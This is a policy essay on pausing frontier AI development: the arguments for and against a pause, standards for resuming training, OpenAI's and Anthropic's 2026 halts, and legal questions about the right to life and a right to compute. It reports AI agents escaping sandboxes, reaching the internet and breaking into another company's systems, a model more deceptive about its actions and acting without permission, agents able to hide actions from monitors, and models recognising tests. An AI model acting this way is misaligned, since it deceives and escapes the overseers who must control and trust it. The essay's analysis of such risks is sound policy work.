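The argument from rivals assumes that if one developer stops, another will build anyway. This is false under a pause that binds every developer and that governments can enforce, so a careful company could not then defend its own work by saying that its rivals would continue. Similarly, if the police disarmed the soldiers, Jim would have no reason to shoot anyone and no grounds to object that the police had taken his gun too.

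Opponents can still doubt that such a pause is possible. Bostrom warns that countries might cheat on an agreement through secret programs, or that AI work might move to the least cooperative states. These are good objections to a treaty that nobody can verify. If half the countries with advanced AI industries stayed outside the treaty, it would amount to a unilateral pause by the other half, and the argument from rivals would apply again. But Bostrom's objections are to weak enforcement, so they are as much a reason for better inspections as for giving up on a pause.

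A developer that says it builds only because of its rivals should therefore want someone to stop every developer, itself included. Carlsmith meets this test, and Anthropic partly meets it by endorsing the July 2026 letter on pacing AI research. If a company used its rivals as an excuse while lobbying against any rule that would restrain them, it would be helping to create the competition that it says forces it to build.

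The two arguments also weaken each other. If rivals would build the same systems just as soon, a company that stopped alone would hardly delay the cures, so it could not claim that millions of people would die if it stopped. If its pause really would delay the cures by years, its rivals must be years behind, and it would have time to make its systems safer before they caught up. The argument from delay is therefore strongest against a pause by every company, to which the argument from rivals does not apply.

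## What developers would have to show before resuming

A developer that cannot justify a high risk by pointing to cures or rivals has to lower the risk and show that it has. Elmore thinks campaigners do not owe companies a list of conditions, but officials will need a standard for judging applications to resume training. Proposed standards include a proof that the system is safe, agreement among scientists, a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe, safeguards that match what the model can do, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

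### Proof of safety

PauseAI would let development resume when people can build "provably safe AI". Researchers have proved some software correct. In 2009, an Australian team finished a proof that seL4, the central part of an operating system, does exactly what its specification requires. The program has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. A computer can check every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust the people who wrote the proof.

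The team succeeded because it could write down exactly what the program should do. Nobody knows how to write "does not help anyone kill people" in terms that a mathematician could apply to a model with a trillion parameters, so no developer could meet a literal demand for proof today. Even if someone found a way to write it, people would still have to judge whether the theorem covered every danger that mattered.

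PauseAI's proposal would also let an agency approve particular training runs during the pause if developers could assure their safety, so that researchers could learn from larger systems. But PauseAI concedes that it is hard to predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The agency would therefore have to decide without the most important evidence, and would probably approve only runs slightly larger than ones that had gone well.

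### Agreement among scientists

The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its prohibition until the public supports the work and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. It leaves the choice of evidence to the scientists, but doesn't name anyone to decide which scientists count or how many must agree.

A poll of AI researchers would almost certainly fail this test today, since their median answer in the 2023 survey was 5 percent. A later poll might pass for bad reasons, because companies employ many of the people who know frontier models best, and researchers who think the work is too dangerous may quit. Officials could exclude anyone a developer pays, but they would lose some of the best-informed respondents.

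Scientists can also agree and be wrong. When the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in March 1954, its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. It did react, and the explosion was 15 megatons. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Those physicists understood nuclear reactions far better than anyone now understands what goes on inside an AI model.

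### A ceiling on the probability

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside suggested a ceiling of 0.001 percent a century. That is 1 chance in 100,000 over a hundred years or, spread evenly, 1 in 10 million a year. Regulators already publish figures of this kind for the risks that factories and reactors impose on the public, and the British ones are unusually explicit:

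| Event | Highest chance per year |
|---|---|
| An industrial site kills a particular member of the public (limit of what regulators tolerate) | 1 in 10,000 |
| An industrial site kills a particular member of the public (level they treat as broadly acceptable) | 1 in 1 million |
| An accident at an industrial site kills 50 or more people (limit) | 1 in 5,000 |
| An accident at a nuclear site kills 100 or more people (limit for a new site) | 1 in 100,000 |
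| An accident at a nuclear site kills 100 or more people (level the regulator aims for) | 1 in 10 million |
| AI causes a catastrophe for all humanity (suggested ceiling) | 1 in 10 million |

The AI ceiling is strict for each person, since it allows only a tenth of the risk that British regulators treat as broadly acceptable. But it looks lax for humanity as a whole, because it allows an event that could kill 8.2 billion people the same yearly chance that the nuclear regulator targets for an accident that kills 100. If the permitted chance fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the ceiling would be 1 in 820 trillion a year. No developer could show that, and it would be odd to demand it when an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives about once in 100 million years.

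The relevant comparison depends on whether people's complaints can be added together. A contractualist who considers each person's prospects separately would look at the limits for individuals, while McCarthy, who thinks that rights combine, would look at the number of deaths. But most published estimates of the danger from AI are far above the ceiling on either view. The researchers' median of 5 percent is 5,000 times the ceiling, and even Barnett's 1 percent is 1,000 times it.

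A government would also have to divide the allowance among developers, because otherwise every company could claim all of it. If companies trained 50 frontier models a year, each model's share would be only 1 in 500 million.

### Why nobody can measure the risk like a reactor's

Engineers estimate a reactor's risk by breaking an accident into steps. Suppose a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the backup pumps fail one time in 1,000, and the building around the reactor leaks in one such accident in ten (the figures are invented). If these failures are independent, the reactor will release radiation in this way about once in 10 million years. Engineers can check figures like these without waiting that long, because power stations have recorded how often thousands of similar pipes and pumps fail.

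Risk estimates can be badly wrong. An American study in 1975 put the yearly chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 for each reactor of the designs it examined. By the end of March 2011, commercial reactors worldwide had operated for roughly 14,000 reactor-years, and five had suffered severe meltdowns, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, a rate of about one per 3,000 reactor-years.

An AI model has no parts with known failure rates. A developer can count how often a model misbehaves in tests, but the model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Showing that failures are very rare also takes many tests. If a model passes n independent tests without failing, its failure rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence, by a common statistical rule. By that rule, a developer would need 30 million tests without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 10 million. The tests would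 have to resemble real use, and each new model would have to be tested again.

A developer also cannot estimate the risk of all its safeguards failing together by simply multiplying their failure rates. If the sandbox (a sealed computing environment), the monitor and the model's training to obey each failed one time in 1,000, and did so independently, all three would fail together only once in a billion. But a model clever enough to escape the sandbox is also more likely to fool the monitor. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI set AI agents to attack its own research systems. The company said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that the agents had escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them.

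A ceiling could still be useful because it shows how far a developer's evidence falls short. Officials could also set similar limits for smaller events that do leave a record, such as agents escaping a sandbox.

### Dangerous abilities and matching safeguards

To resume after a conditional pause, a developer has to show only that its safeguards match what the model can do, so no one has to estimate the overall probability of catastrophe. The developer provides this evidence after training the model, which Elmore thinks is too late.

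Several companies have policies roughly like this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that the policies include conditions for halting development if a company's safeguards are inadequate. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, it needs them during development too.

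OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level in 2026. One way for a model to qualify is to find and exploit unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September Astra had built a complete attack that escaped a hardened browser's defenses and ran commands on the underlying computer, and that OpenAI concluded Astra had reached the Critical level.

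OpenAI also tested the safeguards. When it tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then gave both models very hard hacking tasks and set traps to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and went ahead with the release.

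So a developer can already meet a condition of this kind, at least in its own judgment. OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the tests and marked the results. At a refusal rate of 91.5 percent, about one trick in 12 got past the model, so the public's safety depends on how many of those the other safeguards catch.

Success with one model does not carry over to the next. Later in September, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

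InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies across the industry show adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set limit. At the first limit, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

The proposed limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that these figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more dangerous without crossing the limit, unless other tests caught the change.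 The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### Safety cases

Test results mean little without an explanation of what follows from them, which a safety case provides. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer states a claim, such as "agents in this training run cannot reach the internet", breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that a reviewer can challenge any step. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a disaster on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator writes the case, and a regulator must accept it before the platform may operate.

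*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough both to develop and to deploy. It defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable. A government could require a safety case showing that a system stays under a risk ceiling of 1 in 10 million, or under a much looser one.

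On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks. The guidelines, summarized in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Under them, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, use partly trained versions of it to attack their own sandboxes, and keep records of its actions that nobody can alter. A live monitor should be able to pause the run automatically. The automated graders that reward the model should not see its step-by-step reasoning, because the model might then learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while doing something else.

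Under one guideline, developers should track whether a model recognizes tests and set a level of recognition that blocks the work, which comes close to an exit condition. The other guidelines are mostly precautions, and a company could take all of them without showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines also cover only RL training, so they don't address what happens when people use the finished model.

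Safety cases have failed in mature industries too. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people responsible for it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. A company with billions of dollars at stake in a training run has a stronger motive to assume that its system is safe, so its safety case needs a reviewer who is able and willing to reject it.

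### What stopped and restarted in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026. OpenAI did so mainly because its models had acted outside the limits people had set for them, and it doubted that its safeguards would contain stronger models.

The smallest of these halts involved a model built for long tasks. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it paused internal access after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. It then turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring the model's whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

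A much larger halt followed in response to a July break-in by OpenAI's agents into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it immediately stopped research in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer while it checked its safeguards in smaller ones. It restarted that run on 28 August, after adopting new safety and security requirements, but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

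One of the new rules puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. If the monitoring system raises an alarm that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computation it covers.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI had barred internet access and fixed flaws that its attacking agents found. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, the company said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing.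 That is decent evidence against easy escapes, but it doesn't rule out difficult ones, which will become easier as models improve.

Anthropic decided to delay pretraining new frontier models by six weeks (pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text). According to InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch, Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents. A delay of a set length, like this one or the pause that the 2023 letter requested, ends when the time is up, whether or not anyone has made training safer.

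The evidence behind OpenAI's restarts suggested only that agents were less likely to escape from its training systems. The company had not shown that the models it would train there were safe to build, which is what Elmore wants to know.

### Who decided, and whether outsiders had a say

OpenAI made these decisions itself. Under the 2025 version of its framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for dangerous models. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release. These reviews give people inside the company more chances to object, without giving outsiders a vote.

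No report indicates that outside evaluators had a say in the October restart. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards. But METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they announced their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

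The review is a good argument for outside evaluators, since they found weaknesses in systems that OpenAI relied on. An embedded evaluator, who works inside a company with continuing access to its systems and staff, would probably find more. But access does not give an evaluator the power to stop the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and plant managers have to take them seriously because the commission can order a reactor to shut down. If an AI evaluator can only publish a report, the company still decides whether to continue. An evaluator who needs the company's invitation to return may also lose access after a harsh report.

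Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI says that when it pauses to its own disadvantage, it doesn't know whether its rivals are taking comparable precautions, and shared standards would help with that. But the companies would be writing the conditions for their own work, as the biologists did at Asilomar. The biologists' rules were also reviewed by an outside panel of Cambridge residents, and the companies have no equivalent yet.

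### The standard that each view implies

Two people could accept all of OpenAI's results for Astra and still disagree about whether the company should have continued. A supporter of a conditional pause could say yes if an independent body had checked the tests. Elmore would say no, because a model that passes such tests could still impose a serious risk on everyone. Someone who weighs benefits would ask whether more time would reduce the risk enough to make up for the deaths during the wait. Few people have stated a full standard for resuming, so the standards in the table are reconstructions.

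| View | What someone would have to show | Who should judge | Whether anyone can show it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public's right comes first | The developer shows, before training, that the risk to everyone is very low | A public body independent of the developers, with advice from independent scientists | No |
| Developers have a liberty to build | The government shows that the work causes or will cause harm; otherwise the work resumes | Legislators and courts | For particular harms, such as agents breaking into other companies' systems, but not for extinction |
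| Conditional pause | The developer shows that the model is below the danger level, or that its safeguards match its abilities | A regulator or independent evaluator; at present, the company | Only in the company's own judgment |
| Weighing of benefits | Whoever decides shows that more waiting would cost more lives than it saved | A government, or several acting together | Only by relying on estimates that nobody can check |

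## What the law says about the two rights

A standard for resuming work binds a company only if someone with legal authority imposes it. Campaigners who want governments to impose one can cite the right to life, which most countries have promised by treaty to protect. Developers can cite the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech and, in Montana, a new "right to compute".

### From the right to life to a duty to regulate

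*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that international law already requires states to regulate AI that threatens human existence. It applies the precautionary principle because experts disagree about whether AI could end humanity but cannot rule it out. Governments endorsed this principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The paper contends that the principle has since become a general principle of international law and covers dangerous technologies as well as pollution. It also argues that the right to life requires states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them, and that precaution extends this duty to grave threats of unknown likelihood.

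Treaties forbid only "arbitrary" killing, since police and soldiers may sometimes kill lawfully. To judge whether a killing is arbitrary, the article uses a test from the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under this test, the answer depends on whether the law authorized the killing, whether it was in proportion to its purpose, and whether a less harmful method was available. According to the article, no purpose, even medical research or national defense, could justify AI work that ended in human extinction.

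A government that lets a company train an AI model is permitting a risk of death, not certain death. Airlines may fly because crashes are so rare, even though no airline's purpose would justify crashing a full plane. Similarly, whether the risk from AI is out of proportion to its purpose depends on how likely a disaster is.

The claim about precaution is the weakest part of the argument, and the article's own footnotes cite much of the evidence against it. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general principle of international law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held, in a case about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof. The article acknowledges that a reversal lacks enough international support, but favors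 one for AI because developers know most about their own systems. In a climate case before the European Court of Human Rights, Switzerland called the precautionary principle too vague to guide decisions properly, and Austria denied that it was a universal principle of customary law.

Under a more modest version of the principle, which has better support, governments may act on uncertain evidence but do not have to. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's appeal body held that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from a qualified and respected source. A country that paused AI could use this ruling to defend itself against a trade complaint, but nobody could use it to force a government to act. Even if states have a duty to regulate, the article does not specify what form the regulation should take, so a government might argue that it had done enough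 by making companies report their safety tests.

### A claim against governments, not companies

Human rights treaties bind states. The United Nations has guiding principles under which companies should respect human rights, but these create no legal obligation. The right to life in the Covenant therefore entitles a person to have her government protect her, but not to have OpenAI stop training a model. To sue the company, she has to rely on her country's laws.

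Governments have to control private companies, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, which sets out how the committee reads the right to life. States must protect people from all reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private entities, and a state may violate the right even if nobody dies. The duty also covers companies whose work foreseeably and directly endangers people abroad. On this reading, the United States has a duty to protect a farmer in Chad if an American company endangers his life in this way. But the committee requires only reasonable measures that do not burden the state disproportionately, and it mentions precaution only in connection with the environment.

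The committee comes closest to the order that Elmore wants when it discusses autonomous weapons. It says that states should not develop and deploy weapons that lack human compassion and judgment unless someone has established that their use complies with the right to life. That puts the burden of proof on those who want the weapon. A campaigner could argue that an AI system capable of killing everyone deserves at least as much caution, but the committee was writing about machines built to kill.

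The Covenant is also hard to enforce where most frontier AI companies are based. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that its main articles were not "self-executing", so American judges cannot apply them unless Congress passes a law. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The committee's comments are influential but do not bind even countries that have accepted the Covenant in full.

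### When courts treat a threat as foreseeable

The European Court of Human Rights can issue binding judgments against 46 countries, including Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. One of its most useful cases for campaigners concerns a rubbish tip in Istanbul. In May 1991 experts warned that the tip had nothing to prevent methane from the rotting waste from exploding. Almost two years later the methane exploded and killed 39 people in the slum next to the tip. Mr. Öneryıldız, who lost nine relatives, took Turkey to court.

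The European Court of Human Rights ruled for Öneryıldız, even though Turkey argued that the danger had not been immediate and that he had knowingly chosen to live there illegally. The court held that the duty to protect life covers any activity, public or private, that may endanger it. A state must regulate how dangerous activities are licensed, set up, operated, secured and supervised, and the public has a right to information about the danger. The ruling is a good basis for arguing that European governments should license frontier AI.

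But the experts in Istanbul had described what might happen and why. Warnings about AI are rarely as specific about the site or mechanism, although a report that a company's agents keep escaping from their sandbox would come closer. The court also ruled only after the explosion. In an earlier case about police protection, it had said that the authorities must act when they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life. A government could argue that the risk of extinction is neither real nor immediate.

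Climate change is a better comparison, because the worst harm is in the future and threatens almost everyone. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a complaint by four women and an association of older Swiss women that their government was doing too little about global warming. According to the court's *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*, people have a right to effective state protection from the serious effects of climate change on their lives and health. But the court based its decision on the right to private and family life and chose not to examine the right to life separately. A commentary in the Cambridge International Law Journal argues that the judgment still made it easier to bring a right-to-life claim, by moving from requiring an imminent threat towards requiring a foreseeable one.

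In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the four women's own claims because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough. The court set an especially high threshold for individuals because it does not hear complaints that people bring simply on behalf of the public. It allowed the association's claim to proceed. If an AI system might kill everyone, no one person is in more danger than the rest, so a campaign group might likewise have a better chance in court than any of its members.

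*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also cites a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats to life that rising seas could pose in 10 to 15 years. The committee did not find a violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands. Governments could likewise say they still had time to protect people from AI until the danger was close, and Elmore would reply that nobody can tell when it is close.

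Courts have already heard claims that a scientific project might destroy the world. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. An American appeals court ruled in 2010 that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle anyone to sue. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint that year. It held that the complainant had to show at least a conceivable way for the experiment to cause the alleged harm, however large that harm was. Someone suing over AI would have better evidence, because many people who build AI say it may not be safe, whereas the collider's own physicists thought it was. But she would still have to explain how a particular company's work could kill her.

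### Whether training a model is speech

American lawyers who think the Constitution protects AI development often start with Daniel Bernstein's case. In the 1990s, as a graduate student in California, he wrote an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an arms export license to publish it. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one in Bernstein v. Department of Justice that his source code was speech, because programmers use code to explain ideas to one another. The court struck down the licensing rule because officials could refuse a license almost at will and applicants had no prompt way to challenge them in court. It later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before they did. The ruling is therefore influential but not binding.

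Later courts agreed that code can be speech but allowed governments to regulate what it does. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges reasoned that Congress was restricting the program's ability to unlock discs, not the ideas it expressed.

Training a frontier model mostly means running code on thousands of chips for months. A limit on computation would not stop anyone from publishing the code or describing the method, so a court would probably treat it either as a rule about conduct or as a restriction on speech regardless of content. Such a speech restriction can survive if it serves an important purpose and burdens much less speech than a ban on ideas would. But American law puts some burden of proof here on those who want to stop the work, because the government has to show that the harm is "real, not merely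 conjectural", as the Supreme Court put it in a 1994 case about cable television.

The burden is lighter when national security is at stake. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the video app TikTok to cut ties with its Chinese owner or shut down in the United States. The justices accepted the government's prediction that China might misuse Americans' data, without requiring proof that it had already done so.

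An agency that approved or rejected models according to their values or opinions would be harder to defend under the Constitution, because it would be regulating the content of a model's output. Dean Ball's argument that the Constitution protects a developer's choice of values is most persuasive against such an agency, and much less persuasive against a flat limit on computation, which would apply regardless of a model's values.

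Courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her teenage son, who had been talking with one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge declined to hold, at that early stage of the case, that the chatbot's output was speech. Even if another court held that a model's output is protected speech, that protection would not necessarily extend to training the model.

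In 1979 an American judge weighed free speech against the right to life when the government asked him to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. He issued the order, reasoning that a mistake in the magazine's favor could lead to nuclear annihilation, after which nobody could exercise any rights. The government dropped the case that autumn when others published similar information, so no higher court decided whether he was right. No court appears to have ruled on whether a government may stop a company from training an AI model because the model might be catastrophically dangerous.

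### The right to compute

Montana has gone further than the federal courts with its legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which the governor signed on 16 April. Under the act, the state may restrict the private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources" only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. These resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so the act covers training a model. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* explains that this is strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American constitutional law, and that the government bears the burden of proof. Developers in Montana therefore have something close to a claim-right to build, at least against the state.

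The act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the state cannot achieve by less restrictive means. It gives four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under the control of AI has a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content;
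- preventing or ending nuisances that data centers create.

None of these is about AI that escapes human control or kills large numbers of people. But the list is not exhaustive, and a judge could hardly deny that preventing mass death is an interest of the highest order. Montana would have more trouble showing that a halt was demonstrably necessary, because much of the evidence is estimates that nobody can check.

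An earlier version of the Montana Legislature's bill would have required operators of AI-run infrastructure to be able to switch the AI off and return control to people within a reasonable time. The final act requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which operators write after they deploy the system. But it gives the state more grounds for restricting AI than the earlier version, which recognized only interests in public health or safety.

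The act limits only state and local government, so it would not block a national pause under federal law. Montana's legislature could repeal it or add an exception for frontier AI. That would be harder if judges accepted the act's claim that the right already follows from the property and free speech clauses of the state constitution.

New Hampshire considered a similar bill in 2026, but it went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). ALEC, which drafts model bills for state legislators, had supported it partly because complicated AI rules could burden small and medium-sized businesses. That worry is reasonable for a law that covers every business that uses AI, but it has little bearing on a pause that would apply to the few companies able to train frontier models.

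### Forbidding a danger or charging for the harm

A government can forbid a dangerous activity, or allow it and make people pay for any harm they cause. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described this choice in 1972. Under a property rule, nobody may take what belongs to you unless you agree, while under a liability rule, someone may take it and pay a price that a court sets. A pause would protect people's lives with something closer to a property rule, whereas ordinary lawsuits over AI accidents use a liability rule.

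Liability spares officials from having to estimate the risk in advance, and it gives companies a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works well when companies know more about their risks than officials do, but badly when companies could not pay for the harm or victims might not sue. AI developers know more about their risks than officials do, but a catastrophe would cost more than they could pay.

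Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 2 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. It could halve the risk for $3 billion. That would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, so the precaution is well worth it to society. But the company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so the precaution would reduce its own expected losses by only $1 billion, and managers who cared only about money would not buy it.

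To reduce this problem, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages to the ordinary damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that companies pay for the larger risk while they still can. If such accidents were 100 times as likely as the $10 trillion disaster, punitive damages of $100 billion per accident would make the company bear the full expected cost. For human extinction, at $10 million a life, the same calculation gives $820 trillion per accident, which no company could pay. Courts would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and the Supreme Court rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary damages. Weil's proposal is therefore much better suited to a large disaster than to extinction.

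The United States regulates nuclear power through both licensing and liability. Reactor owners need a license before they build, and they must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund for accidents. The insurance and the fund together would cover about $16 billion.

### Powers to stop development in late 2026

No major country appears to require a license to train a frontier model, or official approval to resume training after a pause. Governments' existing powers mostly concern finished products.

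Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It can require a company to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model's release in the EU or order its withdrawal. These powers give companies a strong reason to be careful. But the act mostly exempts research and testing before release, and a company could train a model elsewhere and keep it out of Europe.

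The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the act. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable. This promise is the closest thing to an exit condition in European regulation, but the company is the first to judge whether the risks are acceptable.

China requires companies to submit many generative AI services for a security assessment before offering them to the public. Its 2023 rules exempt developers that do not offer their systems to the public, so a company does not need approval under them just to train a system.

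California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. The state can fine a company that breaks these rules, but the law doesn't let officials stop a training run. The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

The US government has some indirect powers over AI developers. It can use export controls to limit who can access a model, as it did with Anthropic's Fable. The Federal Trade Commission has also made companies delete models in settlements over how they obtained personal data. These powers could seriously disrupt a developer's work, but Congress did not design either of them for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to build.

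A president who ordered companies on their own authority to stop training would probably face a lawsuit. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, even though he said a strike would endanger national security. To order a general halt to frontier training, a president would need a new law or a persuasive argument that an existing one allowed it.
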